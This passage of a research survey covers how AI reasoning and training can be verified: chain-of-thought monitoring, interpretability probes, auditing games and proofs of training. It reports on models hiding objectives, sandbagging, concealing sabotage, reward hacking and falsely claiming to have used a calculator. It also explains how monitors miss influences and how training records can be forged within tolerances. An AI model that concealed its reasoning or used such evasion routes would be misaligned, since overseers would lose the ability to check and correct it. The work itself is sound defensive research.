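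Monitorability and predictive faithfulness can change independently. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to write shorter chains of thought. Scores on the prediction test fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, but monitors could mostly still tell when a user's preferences or a misleading cue had influenced an answer. The scores fell mainly because the models had become less consistent. Before training, one model answered yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for 99 per cent of the others, and named glucose as the deciding factor. After training, it still named glucose, but its answers followed glucose less reliably, and its prediction score fell from 77 to 12 per cent. A low score can therefore result from inconsistent answers as well as from a poor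 explanation.

### Why hard tasks may force reasoning into text

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that a model has to write out part of its reasoning when a task is hard enough. Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, which process each word through a fixed stack of layers. Layer 10 can use what layer 9 computed for earlier words, but not what layer 40 computed for them. Only the words the model writes carry results from the top of the stack back to the bottom. A calculation whose steps each depend on the one before therefore cannot run longer than the stack unless it passes through the text. If every step took two layers, an 80-layer model could do at most 40 dependent steps before it had to write something down.

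On this view the chain of thought serves as working memory. Korbak and colleagues add that people can normally understand it, because models learn to write from human language. They distinguish the need to think out loud from a mere tendency to do so, which training could remove. The argument would explain why, in the experiments of Lanham and colleagues, the text mattered much more for algebra than for easy science questions. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues used it in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) to explain the failures in hint tests, since a model that can answer a question without writing can make up its reasons afterwards.

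Korbak and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the argument. It shows that some reasoning must pass through the text, but the part that matters to a checker may be short enough to happen within the model's layers without being written down. A model could in principle use words with private meanings, and some harmful actions may not need much reasoning. The limit on depth comes from the Transformer design, so models that reason in internal values over many rounds might not need to write anything.

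*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found that a model that refines whole blocks of text, instead of writing one word after another, was about as easy to monitor as an ordinary Gemma model. The model still wrote the blocks in order, which may partly explain the result. It did not misbehave in the one test of misbehaviour, so the comparison does not cover monitoring for misbehaviour.

### When the text is necessary but incomplete

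In October 2026, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues tested whether monitoring a chain of thought is reliable when the model needs it to reach the answer, in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They gave Qwen3-8B the records of patients with thyroid conditions and asked it to choose among ten diagnoses. They counted the chain of thought as necessary if the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of reaching the correct diagnosis without it. In those cases, the model could not have chosen the answer first and made up the reasoning afterwards.

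The researchers then deleted one fact from the record, such as the patient's sex, and sampled at least 1,000 new chains of thought where they needed precise estimates. If the model gave the correct diagnosis 50 per cent of the time with the fact and 40 per cent without it, the fact would account for at least 10 of every 50 correct answers, or 20 per cent. By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of correct answers, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine", a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24 per cent. The chains of thought almost never presented either fact as a reason, not counting mentions made while copying out the record.

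Bürger and colleagues tested whether a fact such as the patient's sex affected only the model's final choice, in a single internal step after the written reasoning. They took chains of thought that the model had written without the fact and found the point where its answer settled. They then inserted the fact into the prompt, kept the existing text and the internal values behind it fixed, and asked for the answer. This produced only about 7 per cent of the full effect for sex and 14 per cent for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence had therefore come from changes to the reasoning as the model wrote it, though the model did not give either fact as a reason.

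A fact can influence an answer without appearing in the chain of thought by slightly shifting many steps that are mainly about something else. Bürger and colleagues expect the text to become reliable again when a behaviour needs a long run of steps devoted to it, but they have not tested this. If a process rule limits which information a model may use, the chain of thought can therefore be indispensable to the answer and still leave out forbidden information that influenced it.

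The finding has limits. The models had at most 31 billion weights, and the influences were harmless, since a patient's sex can be relevant to a diagnosis. The researchers had to assume that a good explanation should mention any fact with a large enough effect. Their score also doesn't penalize false claims of influence, so a model could score perfectly by naming every fact in the record as a reason.

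### Trends in unwritten reasoning

Whether a task requires written reasoning depends on the model as well as the task. As models become able to do more within their layers, fewer tasks will require it, as Korbak and colleagues warned. Larger models do more computing for each word, which gives them more room to reason without writing. OpenAI found that a developer could often replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, and get similar ability with better monitorability. OpenAI calls the extra computing and slightly lower ability a "monitorability tax". It trained each size of model only once for this comparison, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

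More recent evidence suggests that unwritten reasoning is growing. *What Affects Chain-of-Thought Monitorability across the Model Lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, November 2026) found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining. Earlier that year, the UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* used 25 expert interviews to map how oversight might weaken. In December, the institute's *How AI Systems Are Becoming Harder to Monitor* reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Deliberate concealment is a separate concern. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that leading models followed instructions about the form of their reasoning at most 15.4 per cent of the time, but the December report found that newer models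 had become better at controlling it.

If less of a model's reasoning appears in its text, even a monitor that reads the text perfectly will miss more of that reasoning. The institute judged that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning. Guan and colleagues designed their evaluations to work with whatever a monitor can observe, including a model's internal values, so researchers can use the same tasks to test how much those values help a monitor.

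## Experiments that look inside the model

Each layer of a model produces a long list of intermediate values, called activations, for every word. A verifier who has the model's weights can read the activations behind an answer and overwrite some of them to see whether the answer changes. The developer must still prove that its customers are using the same weights.

### Reading the activations

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one piece of information in the activations. It multiplies each activation by a number learned from labelled examples, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. These numbers define a direction in the space of possible activations.

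In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (November 2026) trained probes on DeepSeek-14B, which had examined 200 pieces of code for security flaws. They fed each written analysis back into the model, averaged the activations over the opening passage, and tested whether a probe could detect whether the analysis contained a particular step, such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes scored an analysis with the step higher than one without it 84 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the step.

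However, the model was reading the analysis at the time, so its activations would have reflected the text anyway. A classifier that saw only the text did about as well as the probes. The probes' advantage over this classifier was no greater on the model's own reasoning than on another model's analyses. The probes show that the information was present, but not that the model used it to reach its verdict.

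Such methods can also find patterns that mean nothing. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for making many comparisons. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues warn that probes, and even some causal methods, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Running the same analysis on an untrained network is therefore a useful control.

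### Changing the activations

An ablation removes a piece of information from the activations to test whether the model needs it. While the model worked, Li and colleagues held its activations at their average value along the probe's direction for identifying a vulnerability. This changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases. Doing the same with each of five random directions changed between 5 and 11 verdicts. Two runs without intervention gave identical texts, so chance variation between runs cannot explain the changes.

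This is causal evidence, which the probe alone could not provide, but it is fairly weak. A difference this large from the random directions would arise by chance about 5 per cent of the time, before correcting for multiple tests. The researchers could compare verdicts in only 36 of the 59 cases because the other outputs were too unclear to score.

Patching copies activations from one run into another. Li and colleagues used it to study a planted hint, a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong answer. One question concerned Pope Urban II's discussion of Jerusalem. Without the hint the model correctly chose pilgrimages, and with it the model chose the rebuilding of trade routes. The researchers copied activations from the run without the hint into the run with it and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer recovered:

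restoration = (m after patching − m with hint) ÷ (m without hint − m with hint)

Here m is the model's score for the correct option minus its score for the hinted one. If m is 4 without the hint, −2 with it and 1 after patching, the restoration is 3/6, or one half.

The aim was to find a small set of activations that carried the hint's influence. Patching them should restore the answer more in cases where the hint had changed it than in similar cases where it had not. Seven tests failed to establish such a set. One of them scanned 144 places (six layers at 24 word positions). Some looked promising, as some will by chance among that many, but the effect disappeared in follow-up tests. The hint's influence may be spread across the network, or these methods may be too limited to find it.

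### When monitors and internal evidence disagree

Li and colleagues also tested monitors on both tasks. For the security task, where they had found internal signals, a jury of three OpenAI models was given the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, and graded each analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury agreed with the human label on 42 per cent of DeepSeek-14B's analyses, compared with 53 per cent for always answering "correct". Across the three models whose analyses it graded, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

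In one case, the model wrote that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory. This is wrong because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character. The jury accepted the claim, but a human expert with the same materials rejected it. A monitor can therefore fail because it doesn't understand the subject, even if the reasoning it reads is faithful.

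On the hint task, by contrast, a monitor correctly classified all 22 test cases as changed or unchanged by the hint, although the researchers had found no compact mechanism behind the change. But the monitor had the answer key, and a simple rule that checked whether the model had given the hinted answer also scored 22 out of 22. The monitor's success is no evidence that the written reasoning was faithful, because the task could be done without reading it. Li and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about oversight should list each link from the internal computation to the monitor's verdict, and state which links they tested and which they assumed.

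### Tracing a calculation

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to identify all the steps a model takes from a question to its answer. Researchers at Anthropic applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. They trained a substitute for part of the model. The substitute is made of features, units that each respond to a recognisable pattern, such as a number ending in 6. They then calculated how strongly each feature contributed to later features and to the answer.

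When the model added 36 and 59, the trace showed two parallel routes. One added roughly 36 to roughly 60 to estimate a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, in which 6 and 9 make 15 and the 1 carries over to the tens. That method also gives the right answer, but it is not what the model did. The researchers point out that a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learns to do sums by a separate process.

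The researchers also tested the trace by swapping one feature for another. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active when the model worked out that a journal volume was published in 1995. When they replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the last digit changed as expected and the model predicted 1998.

The method could also distinguish faithful chains of thought from unfaithful ones. When the model found the square root of 0.64, the trace matched its written working. The model could not directly compute the cosine of 23,423. In one attempt, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the trace suggested that it had guessed. In another attempt, the user had suggested an answer, and the model chose steps that would lead to it.

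A verifier would need this kind of evidence to enforce a rule that written reasoning must be faithful. But these are individual case studies, and the substitute model matched the original's output only about half the time. The traces also leave out part of how the model moves information between words, and some interventions worked only at strengths well above the features' normal activity.

### Auditing games

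In all of these experiments, the researchers knew what they were looking for. In an auditing game, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another group has to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025, using a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in reward models. They first trained it on invented documents describing about 50 such flaws, including a preference for responses that end by recommending films. They then taught it, through further training, to exploit most of the flaws and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams with different levels of access investigated the model, and three found the objective.

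In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. The model also exploited flaws that they had left out of the later training, which suggests that it had learned a general aim. Asking a model to continue a text about an assistant, instead of replying as one, revealed something about the flaws in 11.4 per cent of samples in the original game, but almost never in the replication.

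The replication found a relevant feature using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a small number of active features. The feature was active when the model recommended films, added needless decimals or urged people to vote. However, the researchers already knew about these flaws and were unsure whether finding the feature would have helped a team that didn't know about them.

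AI agents can play the game many times, which people cannot do once they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, rising to 42 per cent when a second process pooled many agents' findings. The most useful tools examined the model's internals or searched its training data. A verifier with only the weights could not search that data.

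Later games covered more kinds of behaviour. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. An agent investigated each model and made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied sandbagging, in which models hide their abilities during tests. One team prepared two sandbagging models and three harmless ones, and another team had to tell them apart.

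| Game | What the auditors could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues | Ordinary chat | 35.5% of investigations succeeded |
| Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues | Chat, and a helper model that wrote many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues | Chat, and a tool that shifted the activations towards "honesty" | 22.3% |
| Taylor and colleagues | Prompts, transcripts and probes | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
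| Taylor and colleagues | The same models, with some further training allowed | 2 of 5 |

Access to a model's internals helped the agent only sometimes. The "honesty" tool made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. A sparse autoencoder pointed to features about competitive programming in a model that wrote the expected test results directly into its code, but the agent missed the behaviour because it asked general questions about coding and never checked whether the model did this. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent detected another model's hidden opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone. With the helper model's texts, which required no access to the internals, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

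In the sandbagging game, probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model but also raised false alarms. The opposing team had trained some models to have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. Training on a single correct example brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model was sandbagging.

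Models that don't conceal sabotage are easier to catch. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. None of the three had learned to conceal its behaviour.

Success rates on planted behaviours may not hold for behaviours that arise naturally. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note that narrow extra training may change only a small, readable part of a model, which would make planted behaviours easier to find. Success also varied with how the behaviour was planted. Across their tools, it averaged 51.3 per cent on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour, and 22.2 per cent on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and been trained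 more strongly against confessing. Taylor and colleagues point out that planted sandbagging could instead be harder to find than the accidental kind, because a model trained directly to underperform need not reason about it in writing.

### Separating motives that produce the same behaviour

A model may write honest answers because its developer wants honesty, or because it expects its grader to reward honesty. While both want the same thing, the answers can be identical. In July 2026, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI published a way to separate these motives, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of writing repeated operations in the Python programming language,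 and a developer that prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers then measured:

grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when the developer prefers them

If the first copy uses comprehensions 70 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Teaching a model only what the grader prefers would be less informative, because the model might assume the user has the same preference, or the documents might make that style of code come up more often.

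Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while gaps between other parties, such as the user and the developer, stayed fairly small. In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. What the documents had taught the model about the grader affected whether it kept this promise far more in the late version than in the early one.

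The researchers checked the method on models whose motives they knew. They trained three models, each to please a different party (the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership), and the test identified the right party each time on a set of short programming tasks. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to hack rewards had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. Because the original also had a gap, a positive result is hard to interpret without a comparison. To see how a model's motives changed during training, a verifier would also need the intermediate versions, which the developer holds.

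### How readable individual neurons are

Researchers turned to tools such as sparse autoencoders because individual neurons, the units that make up part of each layer, often seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts to represent uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

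In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued, as a working hypothesis, that researchers had misread this evidence. On this account, the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape that both contain. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately.

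Other work supports parts of this claim. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons can describe a model's computation as compactly as the features of sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron responds to both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but the neuron adds the name John in both cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

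Even if individual neurons could be interpreted, there would still be many to interpret. In Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), keeping about 8 per cent of the neurons in certain parts of one model for each word raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed for each word rose about twentyfold. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

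Evidence about what neurons can detect is more useful to a verifier. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours planted by extra training. These results are encouraging for ordinary cases, but in theory a model could still contain a backdoor that nobody can detect, even with access to every weight.

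The same study examined models whose developers had tried to make them forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped to show how. A verifier with the weights could use this approach to challenge a developer's claim that a model no longer contains certain knowledge. The verifier still could not determine from the weights whether the developer had ever trained on a particular record, as Thudi and colleagues showed.

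## Tests of records and proofs of training

A verifier cannot tell from the weights alone whether a declared training run on declared data produced a particular model. Researchers have therefore built systems that check the record of the run. Most of these systems replay parts of the run, and their results depend heavily on how closely a replay must match the record.

### Proof-of-Learning

Hengrui Jia, Mohammad Yaghini and colleagues described an early system in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) to help people prove that they owned a model. The real owner can show a record of the training. A thief who has only the weights would have to fake that record, which should take as much work as the training itself.

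The record is a log of checkpoints and data, the kind that Thudi and colleagues later forged. The verifier measures how far the weights moved from one checkpoint to the next, replays the intervals where they moved most, and compares the results with the recorded weights. The comparison needs a tolerance for the rounding differences that occur even when the record is honest. One rule of thumb in the paper sets this tolerance at the average size of a few training updates. With that tolerance, a verifier replaying one update at a time could accept a checkpoint that is wrong by about as much as the update moved the weights.

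A distance also doesn't give the direction of the error. Thudi and colleagues point out that several different checkpoints can lie within the tolerance of the same replay. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01, the record has 1,000 intervals, and training neither amplifies nor undoes small errors. Honest rounding errors of 0.01 point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, so they add up to about 0.3. A forger can point every error the same way and move the weights by 10 while every interval still passes.

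Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe two other ways researchers defeated the system. Some generated artificial data whose updates lead from one chosen checkpoint to the next, so that the replay succeeds even though the claimed training never took place. Others falsified only a modest share of the checkpoints, knowing that replaying many would take the verifier too much computation. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) examines how small the tolerance can be while still accepting a fixed share of honest steps, and allows it to vary from step to step. This limits a forger to smaller deviations, but the tolerance can never be smaller than the noise in honest training.

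### Checking which data a run used

Proof-of-Learning only has to stop a forger who does less computing than the original training took. Choi and colleagues consider a developer who did train the model but lies about the data, and who may do more computing to support the lie than the original training took. The developer gives the verifier the data, the code and the checkpoints.

Their main test relies on the fact that a model temporarily remembers what it has just seen. For any text, they define:

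memorisation = average error on held-out texts − error on this text

The researchers trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, the model's memorisation of each stretch of data was highest at the first checkpoint after training on it, and then faded. The same pattern appeared in published models with up to a billion weights, and was clearer in the larger ones. A verifier can look for this pattern at every checkpoint without retraining, by running the model on 1 per cent of the data. When the researchers faked checkpoints by interpolating linearly between two sets of weights, the model's error on held-out texts looked normal, but the memorisation pattern was missing.

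The test can also put an upper limit on how much of the declared data the developer skipped. The verifier measures how much memorisation of each text rose over the stretch, and finds the value that 10 per cent of held-out texts fall below. If 2 per cent of the declared texts fall below the same value, the developer skipped at most about 2/10 (20 per cent) of them. In trials, this limit distinguished honest stretches even from stretches with 5 per cent of the data missing. The verifier can use a high limit to choose which stretch to replay, though it doesn't prove that the developer skipped anything.

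Choi and colleagues fix the order of the data in advance to block records built from artificial data. The developer hashes the whole dataset and uses the hash, with a short number it chooses, as the seed for both the starting weights and the order. Changing one character in the dataset changes the entire order. A forger who wants a batch that pushes the weights in a particular direction needs to know the weights at that point, but those weights depend on the order, which depends on the contents of the batch.

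To run the new tests on 1 per cent of the data, the verifier would need about 1.3 per cent of the computing used for training. Replaying suspicious stretches would require additional computing.

The memorisation test cannot find undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't know which texts to try. It showed no difference even when the researchers added 50 per cent more data to a stretch of training. The weights did move noticeably further than usual, as they did after a 5 per cent addition of a different kind of data, computer code from GitHub. A verifier who saw such a jump could replay the stretch. But each stretch contained about 490 million tokens (words or pieces of words), so even the 5 per cent addition was about 25 million tokens, far more than a leaked answer key would contain. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses modest additions to a few stretches, and so cannot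 detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. A developer might also hide a larger addition by briefly training with smaller steps than it reported.

The method fixes the data in advance, so it does not work for reinforcement learning. The verifier must also see confidential data and weights, which many developers would refuse to share.

### Proving every step

A zero-knowledge proof of training would keep the data private and cover every update. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes such a proof for adapting an existing model. A developer who uses a forbidden document, skips or reorders an update, or changes a setting has only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof. The verifier sees hashes, totals and confirmation that the run followed the policy. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the training method usually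 stays public, because the program that checks the proof has to encode it.

These proofs have been too slow for large models. Garg and colleagues experimented with very small models in 2023, and Abbaszadeh and colleagues extended the approach to deep networks in 2024 with a system called Kaizen. *zkDL* (2023), by Haochen Sun and colleagues, speeds up proving by combining the proofs for different layers and steps instead of working through them in order. *Training Witnesses* (2026), by Liu and Sharma, reports that zkDL takes less than a second per update for a model with 10 million weights.

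VeriLoRA, a newer system, has handled models with up to 13 billion weights, but only for a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. Proving one step takes about 250 seconds on an A100 chip, so proving 10,000 steps would take one chip about 29 days. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that the developer can fold the separate proofs into one certificate for the whole run. The same overview describes a kind of proof that takes much less computation, which shows that a committed checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. The computation needed does not depend on the length of the run, but the proof does not show which data produced the checkpoint.

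Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue that this expense comes from how researchers have built the proofs so far. In their design, the developer commits to intermediate results from every layer during training. If an auditor later picks a step, the developer reruns it on ordinary chips and proves only a random sample of the numbers in it. If at least 1 per cent of the numbers in a result are wrong, the probability that a sample of 4,605 misses all of them is at most about 10⁻²⁰.

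The proof also covers the calculation the chips actually did, whereas earlier systems first convert the model's decimals to whole numbers and so prove a slightly different one. The auditor installs a device that hashes the traffic between machines, to stop a developer from inventing results for training that never happened. Each proof can carry a running total of FLOP, so a developer that had promised to stay under a limit could not produce a valid proof for any step beyond it.

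Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of a $100 million training run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights. Most of the increase would come from making the chips give identical results every time. They think a working prototype could be ready in about 36 months.

No one has built the system yet, and the proposal lists 13 unsolved problems. According to the proposal, the riskiest is a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass, the part of a step that calculates the gradients, for a network with at least a million weights, and nobody has demonstrated one. zkDL had already covered larger networks using whole numbers, so this presumably means a proof in the chips' own number formats. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, or models that use only some of their weights for each word. Sampling would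 also usually miss very small changes.

### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma wanted a system cheap enough to record every update of a large training run. Their recording program runs beside the training program on the developer's machine. For each update, it records:

- fingerprints of the weights and of the optimiser state (extra values that the training method carries from one update to the next) before the update
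- hashes of the data
- fingerprints of the weights and the optimiser state after the update.

Each record includes a hash of the previous one and is signed with a key that the program uses once and then replaces, so changing an old record would break the chain.

Saving all the weights at every update would make the record far too large. The program instead multiplies each block of weights by a fixed random matrix Q, which has many fewer columns than rows, and hashes the much smaller result:

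fingerprint = hash(weights × Q)

If a row of the model contains 1,000 weights and Q has ten columns, the row's fingerprint is ten weighted sums of those weights. To change the row but keep its fingerprint, a forger has to leave all ten sums the same, which almost certainly requires changing at least eleven weights. The more weights the forger changes, the more likely a random check is to land on one of them.

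After recording the result of an update, the program uses a hash of the record to decide at random whether to replay that update. The developer cannot predict the decision, because it depends on the recorded result. In the tests, the program replayed 1 per cent of updates. For each replay, it runs the declared update again from the saved state, compares the fingerprint and the whole optimiser state, and checks one randomly chosen weight exactly. The system also seals the code for the update and measures its size, since large enough code could contain hidden training data.

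To let people check for particular texts, the program hashes every sequence of a fixed number of tokens in the data. Anyone with a passage can hash it the same way and look for it in the record. A match shows that the passage was in the declared data. If the record is complete, the lack of a match shows that the developer did not use the passage, which the memorisation test could not establish. But the search finds only exact copies, so it would miss a translated or reworded answer key.

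Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. With the largest model split across two chips, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. They measured this over 100 million tokens, a small part of a normal training run. When they swapped, added or removed sequences throughout the training data, the system caught nearly every attack that, judging by earlier research, was large enough to poison a model. They also tried to change the behaviour of a 100-million-weight model without disturbing its fingerprint, but the fingerprint revealed every attempt.

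The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. With 1 per cent of updates checked, a single false update escapes 99 per cent of the time, even if it changes the fingerprint. If the change also preserves the fingerprint, the guarantee becomes:

chance of detection ≥ share of updates checked × share of weights changed

For eleven changed weights out of 100 million, this is about one in a billion, although so small a change might have no effect. The attacks in the tests were spread evenly across many updates, which gave the program many chances to find one. A developer who put a leaked answer key into only one or two batches would very probably escape detection, but the model might not learn much from so little exposure.

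The system also depends on the developer being unable to tamper with the recording program, which holds the signing keys, makes the random draws and runs on a machine that the developer controls. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code and assume that the developer cannot imitate the program, extract its code or alter it without invalidating the record. A developer who obtained the keys could sign an entirely invented record. Liu and Sharma gave the software to an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, which failed to produce a convincing false record in eight hours, but they did not carry out a full professional security audit. The test is some evidence against easy attacks, but a government or large company could spend months on the problem. In principle, a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly could replace the scrambled code, but Liu and Sharma chose scrambling because it is faster.

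The record starts from whatever weights the developer supplies. The verifier can inspect them, but Liu and Sharma make no claim about what an earlier, unrecorded run might have put into them.

### Replay by a committee or another scientist

*OVIG* is for customers who pay a provider to adapt an existing model. The customer chooses the starting weights, the data and the training program, so the provider cannot hide an earlier run in the starting weights. After training, the provider commits to its checkpoints, and a committee replays randomly selected intervals between them.

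The committee compares gradients instead of weights. It calculates the gradient on one batch twice, once with the replayed weights and once with the recorded ones, and ranks the differences by size. It then checks 23 points in this ranking, from near the smallest to the largest, against limits based on honest replays on ten kinds of chip. A single overall distance can miss a large change to a few numbers, but it is much harder to keep such a change within all 23 limits. The limits caught every attempt to save work, such as dropping a tenth of each batch or reusing an old gradient.

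In a harder test, the provider knew the limits and gave each update a small push towards chosen wrong answers, as strong as the check allowed. Without any check, this changed 86 per cent of the targeted predictions of Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. A version of the memorisation test from Choi and colleagues did not lower that rate, probably because the model had still trained on the declared data. With a distance threshold like Proof-of-Learning's, no attack on this model succeeded when the committee replayed one step at a time, but 31 per cent succeeded at intervals of 400 steps and all succeeded at intervals of 2,000. Under OVIG's limits, none succeeded at any interval tested.

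In one experiment, an attack changed all ten targeted predictions of an image classifier but lowered its overall accuracy only from 93.14 to 93.06 per cent. Ordinary tests of the finished model would probably have missed the manipulation.

These detection rates apply only to intervals that the committee opens, and most stay closed. OVIG therefore makes the provider pay a deposit, which it loses if the committee finds a false interval. In an example with 2,000-step intervals, the deposit needed to make cheating unprofitable was $493 if the committee opened 5 per cent of the intervals, and $2,436 if it opened 1 per cent. Such a deposit might deter a company that wants to save on computing, but a developer with a strong reason to hide forbidden data might be willing to risk it.

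Nguyen and colleagues designed SciCheck for scientists, who often do not know their final training procedure until they have tried several. A scientist can experiment freely, then publish a full description of one run before starting it. A second scientist trains a reference model from the same description, compares statistics from the two runs, and replays ten randomly chosen segments of the first scientist's run.

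The statistics caught some kinds of tampering predictably. One measures how consistently the numbers in a gradient point in the same direction. If a cheat reverses the sign of a share s of these numbers, the measure falls to about (1 − 2s)² of its value in an honest run, so reversing 30 per cent cuts it to 16 per cent of that value. But the scientist being checked reports the statistics and could fake them. When the researchers faked part of a run by copying genuine statistics and adding a little noise, the best detector ranked a fake run as more suspicious than an honest one only 56 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

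The replays were the more effective of the two checks. Together, the checks rejected every run with reversed gradients or false labels, and at most 4.4 per cent of honest runs for any type of model. They accepted 31 to 47 per cent of the runs in which a tenth of the steps were fake, mostly because none of the ten replays landed on a fake segment. In one case, a replay did land on a fake segment, but the segment passed because the first 35 of its 50 steps were genuine and the tolerance was loose. The tolerance was loose because the chips did not give identical results each time.

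| System | Largest model tested | Cost of checking | Whom or what the verifier relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion weights | About 1.3% of training, plus any replays | The developer's willingness to share data and weights |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more training time | The protected recording program |
| *OVIG* | 4 billion weights, with only some of them trained | 14.3% more computing, with 5% of intervals opened | An honest majority on the committee |
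| Nguyen and colleagues | 500,000 weights | 1.5 to 2.3 times the cost of retraining | The second scientist |

SciCheck takes more computation than repeating the training because the second scientist has to train a full reference model. Replaying the ten segments takes less than 1.5 seconds at this scale. Repeating the training would not be enough to check the original run, since two honest runs from different starting weights end with different models.

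### Signed claims and private queries

Most people who download a model will never see a full training record. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose that developers publish signed claims about the data, code, software versions and settings behind a model. Each claim would include a hash of the model file, so nobody could attach the claim to another file. Before an organisation used the model, an automatic gate would check the signatures, scan the files and allow, quarantine or block the model. For example, if a model had no signature and came in a format that can run hidden code, the gate would hold it for a person to examine.

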